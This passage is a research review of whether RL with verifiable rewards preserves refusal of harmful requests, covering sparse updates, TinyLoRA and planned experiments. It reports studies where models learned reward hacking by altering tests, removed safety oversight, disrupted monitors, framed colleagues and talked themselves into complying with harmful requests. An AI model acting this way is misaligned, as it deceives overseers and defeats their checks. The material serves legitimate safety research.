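Both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's paths. Cho and colleagues state the size of this ratio as an upper limit on the change, but their proof shows that it equals the change.

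Take a model that complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and refuses it 90% of the time. If both responses earn the same reward, w is the same for both, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. Now suppose that compliance earns 1 and refusal earns 0. With β = 1, compliance has a weight of e, or about 2.718, and refusal has a weight of 1. The new rate of compliance is

0.1 · 2.718 / (0.1 · 2.718 + 0.9 · 1) = 23%

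With β = 0.2, compliance has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and its rate rises to 94%.

Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound for rewards that are related to safety:

|change in safety| ≤ √( χ²(π* ‖ π_ref) )

where π* is the best model under the objective. The χ² divergence is another measure of distance between distributions, the average of (π*/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's paths. In the example, the bound compares with the actual change as follows:

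| β | Compliance after training | Change in safety | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 0.84 | 2.81 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 3.00 |

Since safety is a probability, it cannot change by more than 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Cho and colleagues' listed settings appear to set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. At such low values, even a very weak link between reward and compliance would matter. If complying raised the chance of a reward by one percentage point, β = 0.001 would give compliance a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best model would comply more than 99.9% of the time.

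Real runs stop long before that point. The 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score rose by only 0.6 points, so training had not brought it close to the maximum reward. The theorem therefore describes where unlimited training would lead, and it may greatly overstate the change in an ordinary run.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem applies separately to each training prompt. In a maths run, almost every answer to a training prompt is safe. The covariance is then zero, but only because there is nothing to refuse. The objective doesn't depend on whether the model would refuse harmful requests or comply, since a maths run includes none.

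Prompts share weights, so what a model learns on one kind of prompt can spread to others. If each prompt had its own weights, training on other prompts would leave the model's answers to harmful requests unchanged. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, models trained only on answerable maths problems became much less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable ones. The theorem does not show why refusal would not weaken in a similar way.

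It also does not explain the difference between RLVR and SFT, because it does not model SFT. If the KL penalty were the main source of protection, removing it should have caused much more forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### From maths problems to harmful requests

The evidence that on-policy data limits forgetting comes mostly from benchmark scores. None of Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues reported safety only as part of an average. Both teams also measured KL divergence on the new task, but this gives little direct evidence of how a model's answers to harmful requests have changed.

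*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) shows in more detail how RLVR changes answers to maths problems. It compares Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after RLVR at each position in the answers. On AIME24, the probabilities were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, a recipe with tighter constraints. SFT changed the probabilities at more positions.

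A small average change can still alter behaviour a great deal. Meng and colleagues had the pretrained model write answers to AIME24 problems but replaced fewer than 4% of its tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices. Accuracy rose from about 8% to about 25%, matching the SimpleRL model's. Refusal could also depend on a few tokens, so a low average divergence on harmful requests would not by itself show that refusal had survived.

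The location of the changes is also a reason for caution. In both models, the average divergence was highest near the beginning of the answer. This suggests that GRPO often changes openings, although the way its scores cancel suggested that it might leave them mostly alone. However, Meng and colleagues used only maths problems as prompts, and they measured position as a share of the answer's length, so "near the beginning" may cover far more than the first few words.

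Researchers could measure KL divergence on harmful requests in the public models that Cho and colleagues tested. If on-policy data protects refusal by keeping outputs close to the original model's, the divergence on those requests should be small after RLVR and large after SFT. This divergence should also predict loss of refusal better than divergence on maths problems.

### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

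To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary the source of the answers and the number of changed weights independently. That takes four runs starting from the same model, which should refuse reliably before training. Two runs would use correct maths answers sampled from the current model at every step, and two would use correct answers of similar length from another model. All four would use the same SFT loss, which for the first two amounts to 1–0 Reinforce.

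In each pair, one run would train all the weights and the other only a fixed fifth of them. The fifth should be the update mask from an earlier RLVR run, because the sparse-update explanation depends on where RLVR's changes fall. The researcher would keep and test the weights in fp32, so that rounding could not turn a dense update into a sparse one. The two explanations predict different results in two of the four runs:

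| Weights trained | Model's own answers | Outside answers |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | refusal survives on either explanation | refusal survives only if sparsity protects it |
| All | refusal survives only if own answers protect it | refusal weakens on either explanation |

Some evidence already exists for the two informative cases. Shenfeld and colleagues' fp32 models belong in the bottom left, and they performed as well as the bf16 ones but were not tested for refusal. The evidence for the top right is mixed. Freezing 90% of the weights preserved most of a model's chat ability in Panda and colleagues' experiment, but freezing 67% did little to protect refusal in Wei and colleagues'.

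All four runs should use the same optimiser, learning rate and prompts. The researcher should compare saved copies that have reached the same maths score, since a run that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. The sparse runs would probably make smaller total updates, as in Panda and colleagues' experiment. A fifth run could control for this by training all the weights on outside answers while limiting the total update to the same size as in the sparse run.

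The test would need many harmful requests because the differences could be small. If two models each gave harmful answers 5% of the time, measuring the difference between them to within one percentage point would take about 3,600 requests, more than twice as many as Cho and colleagues used. This estimate treats the models' answers as independent. Each run would also need repeating with several random seeds, since two runs with identical settings could differ by a point or two.

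## Cases in which few weights change and behaviour changes a great deal

Developers use DPO and reinforcement learning to change how a model behaves, and both can do this with sparse updates. DPO changed less than 5% of the weights in the larger Tülu 3 model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve problems by long reasoning while 86% of its weights stayed the same. Changing few weights therefore does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same.

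Simple subtraction gives a more general argument. Suppose a sparse update D turns model A, which complies with harmful requests, into model B, which refuses them. Then

B = A + D, and so A = B − D

If a sparse update D teaches a model to refuse, then applying −D to the trained model removes that refusal. Both updates change the same weights by the same amounts and have the same rank, so a behaviour that a sparse update can teach can also be removed by an equally sparse one. Reinforcement learning on maths may never produce anything like −D. Whether it does depends on which changes the reward favours, and we can't learn that by counting the weights that changed.

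Given this argument, the fourth claim, that a behaviour stays the same if its weights don't change, can still be true only if we count every weight in D among those that refusal depends on. The third claim would then have to be that a maths run changes none of those weights, which nobody has shown.

### Training very few parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes in bf16). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 parameters it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

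Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

ΔW = U Σ (v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ

U and V contain the matrix's leading singular directions, and Σ contains the corresponding singular values. The main experiments use the top two. The P matrices contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u, and matrices in different parts of the model can share them.

Although only thirteen parameters were trained, adjusting a single v shifts nearly every weight (before rounding) in every matrix that uses it. The update is dense and has a rank of at most 2 in each matrix, which makes it almost the opposite of a typical RLVR update. It also lies entirely within the leading directions, which Zhu and colleagues think RLVR avoids, yet the model still learned well.

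The GSM8K result probably exaggerates how much the model learned. In another table, Morris and colleagues give the same starting model a score of 88.2%, taken from a different team's evaluation, so part of the rise from 76% may come from writing answers in the expected format. The gains on harder tests, after training on harder problems, are more convincing:

| Parameters trained | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
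|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%. These shares are approximate because the top and bottom rows come from the other team.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. The model could not have learned much else from the reward. Each reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes over the data, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Switching a model between refusing and complying would take much less information if it can already do both.

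Two experiments described earlier are better evidence about changed weights. Models learned maths well when SGD changed almost none of their weights, and also when Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng froze all but 0.1% of them. A very sparse update can therefore change a model's abilities a great deal. None of these experiments tested refusal.

### Reinforcement learning that strengthens refusal

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's safety without changing its maths ability. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts as training data. The reward was 1 for a safe answer to a harmful prompt or a safe, non-refusing answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

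They compared ordinary DAPO, the GRPO variant that Zhu and colleagues also used, with their own method. Self-ReSET uses a second model to find the point at which the reasoning becomes unsafe. It then restarts some of the training from that point, so that the model learns to recover from its own mistakes. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Safe answers, Fortress | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | MATH500 |
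|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 91.6% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 91.7% |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 91.8% |

On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 44.0% to 17.2% with DAPO and to 4.9% with Self-ReSET. A smaller model, which DeepSeek had trained by SFT on R1's reasoning, improved even more on StrongReject, from 40.1% safe answers to 95.6% with DAPO alone.

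Zhang and colleagues did not count how many weights changed. Their updates may be sparse, since DAPO gave fairly sparse updates in Zhu and colleagues' maths runs, but sparsity also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

The results also count against a simple version of the on-policy explanation. The model learned from its own answers, as it does in a maths run, yet its safety changed greatly and its maths score hardly changed. Training a model on its own answers may limit side effects, but it does not prevent changes that earn reward.

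In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded good behaviour in realistic situations and reported improvements well beyond the areas they trained on.

### Rewards for wrong answers

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers first found this after SFT. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reinforcement learning can cause it too. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini on code and on health, legal and car maintenance advice, using either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers.

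Wang and colleagues then tested the models on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment increased as the models trained on rewards for inaccurate answers. The models also became less coherent later in training, so the researchers used the last mostly coherent saved copy of each.

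This experiment isolates the effect of the reward unusually well because the starting model, the method and the kind of task were the same for both graders. There is no obvious reason for one grader to produce a much denser update than the other. But Wang and colleagues did not count changed weights, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can damage alignment without showing that the update was sparse. A language model following instructions also did the grading, so this was not quite RLVR.

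During reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. In similar SFT experiments on GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own answers. If a model rarely writes harmful answers, there are few for the reward to reinforce. If that is right, safety training partly protects a model against misalignment during reinforcement learning, whether or not the update is sparse.

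Wang and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a direction to its activations at one middle layer. They associate this direction with a "toxic persona". Adding it produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers. Adding a fixed direction at one layer means adding a separate constant to each number in the residual stream there. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would take only 4,096 constants, about one for every two million weights. The experiments described earlier show that a direction like this can also control refusal.

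Wang and colleagues warn that malicious actors could also misalign a model deliberately through a developer's fine-tuning service, including by reinforcement learning.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Developers can accidentally reward a model for cheating, though they are unlikely to reward bad advice on purpose. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by altering the tests its program has to pass.

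Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a model from the o3-mini family. One was trained with a weak grader that missed altered tests, and it eventually tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The other was trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating model more often claimed to have results from tools it could not use, and more often removed safety oversight when that helped it with a task. Reinforcement learning caused this damage too, and again nobody counted how many weights changed.

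In 2025, Anthropic reported that models became more generally misaligned after learning to cheat in coding environments taken from its real training. Outsiders cannot count how many weights changed because Anthropic does not release its models' weights. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families.

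They taught the models about three ways to cheat in one of two ways. In some runs, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In others, SFT on about 70,000 invented documents taught the model about the cheats, and a second round of SFT taught it to follow instructions. Both kinds of run ended with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in some of the most misaligned prompt runs and in all the document runs that learned to cheat:

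| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Average of all tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | prompt | 4.1% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | documents | 12.8% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | documents | 10.0% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | documents | 6.3% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
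| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | documents | 5.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the increase in misalignment in the Olmo models came from a single test. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in random seed framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat from the prompt but became hardly more misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the cheats disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning in general. Most of the models that learned from the prompt were more likely than these controls to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. The document runs are harder to interpret. In Olmo 32B, the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, although cheating then raised it significantly above the control. In Olmo 7B, the control also became slightly more misaligned, so the effect of cheating is less certain.

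These runs would be a poor test of sparsity even if Golechha and colleagues had counted the changed weights, because they trained with LoRA, which, like TinyLoRA, can change nearly every weight in a matrix before rounding. A better test would repeat the prompt runs with all the weights trained, once with AdamW and once with SGD, and compare models that cheat equally often. If sparse updates limit the spread of misalignment, the SGD models should be less misaligned.

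### When the reward seems unrelated to safety

If two equally sparse runs differ only in their reward, and refusal survives one but not the other, the reward must account for the difference. In Cho and colleagues' covariance result, the relation between reward and safety is also decisive, and the number of weights changed does not appear. The claim that sparse updates protect refusal could reasonably be limited to ordinary maths and code runs, since nobody expects refusal to survive a reward for bad behaviour. That restriction would exclude these cases, but it leaves sparsity with much less to explain.

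Sparsity might still reduce side effects when the reward is unrelated to safety, but nobody has published a comparison of refusal after sparse and dense updates from the same harmless reward.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a reward is unrelated to a behaviour. Rewarding correct maths answers seems to have nothing to do with honesty, but it taught Shi and colleagues' models to guess. A reward for passing tests looks harmless, but a model can learn to earn it by altering the tests. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which training for capability led to exploitative behaviour that carried over to new tasks. It warns that this can happen even when the reward is correctly designed, because models can exploit loopholes in the environment.

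The claim that refusal survives because the reward is unrelated to safety can't be tested if researchers call the reward unrelated only after finding that refusal survived. They should decide whether it is unrelated before training, for example by sampling answers from the starting model and checking whether the less safe ones earn more reward. This check would still miss cases where training on maths problems changes how the model responds to harmful requests.

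### Refusal lost through reasoning

A small weight change could have a large effect on behaviour by changing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Yong and Bach found that after harmless training on maths or code, this reasoning often identified a request as harmful and then justified complying with it. For example, it might conclude that someone asking how to steal credit card details could be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the request gave no hint of this. They call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

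Refusal had weakened, but the models could still recognize harm, an ability on which refusal partly depends. When Yong and Bach asked them directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the StrongReject prompts as unsafe.

Yong and Bach tested whether the reasoning itself mattered in 102 cases from s1.1-7B, an SFT model. They measured its activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seemed. After a sentence that excused the request, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the compliance score changed by only −0.2 and the harmfulness score by 0.1. Raising the harmfulness score after an excuse brought back many refusals.

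A model's weights do not change while it writes an answer, so the text it has already written can make the difference between refusing and complying. This fits Latif and colleagues' finding that switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models made their answers less safe.

Most of Yong and Bach's evidence comes from models trained with SFT, including Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. As explained earlier, the two models they list as trained by reinforcement learning alone do not clearly show that RLVR removes refusal. Yong and Bach did not count how many weights changed in any of their models.

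Still, RLVR could plausibly cause the same problem with a sparse update. If Morris and colleagues are right that models need very little training to learn to give longer answers, a maths run could teach a model to reason at length while changing few weights. The model would then have more opportunities to excuse a harmful request, even though the reward had nothing to do with safety. Elcock and colleagues would probably have missed much of this effect because they kept answers short during GRPO. Repeating their experiment with much longer answers and counting the changed weights would test this explanation directly.

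### Unwanted behaviour survives too

If RLVR preserves whatever the reward does not affect, it should preserve bad behaviour as well as good. Two models described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Olmo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on maths, still gave many harmful answers after RLVR.

A developer therefore can't rely on a later maths run to remove a harmful behaviour, though very little training of the right kind may be enough. Wang and colleagues used SFT on insecure code to make GPT-4o misaligned, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

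A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Further SFT on some harmless human-written data raised this rate up to threefold. RLVR might avoid such increases, but the original 7% could easily remain.

The design of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* could help measure how much unwanted behaviour RLVR preserves. One copy of a model trains on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action, another trains on documents in which they choose an aligned one, and a third skips this stage. All three then go through SFT and RLVR. A researcher would need to test the copies after each of these two stages to separate their effects, and count the weights that changed during RLVR.
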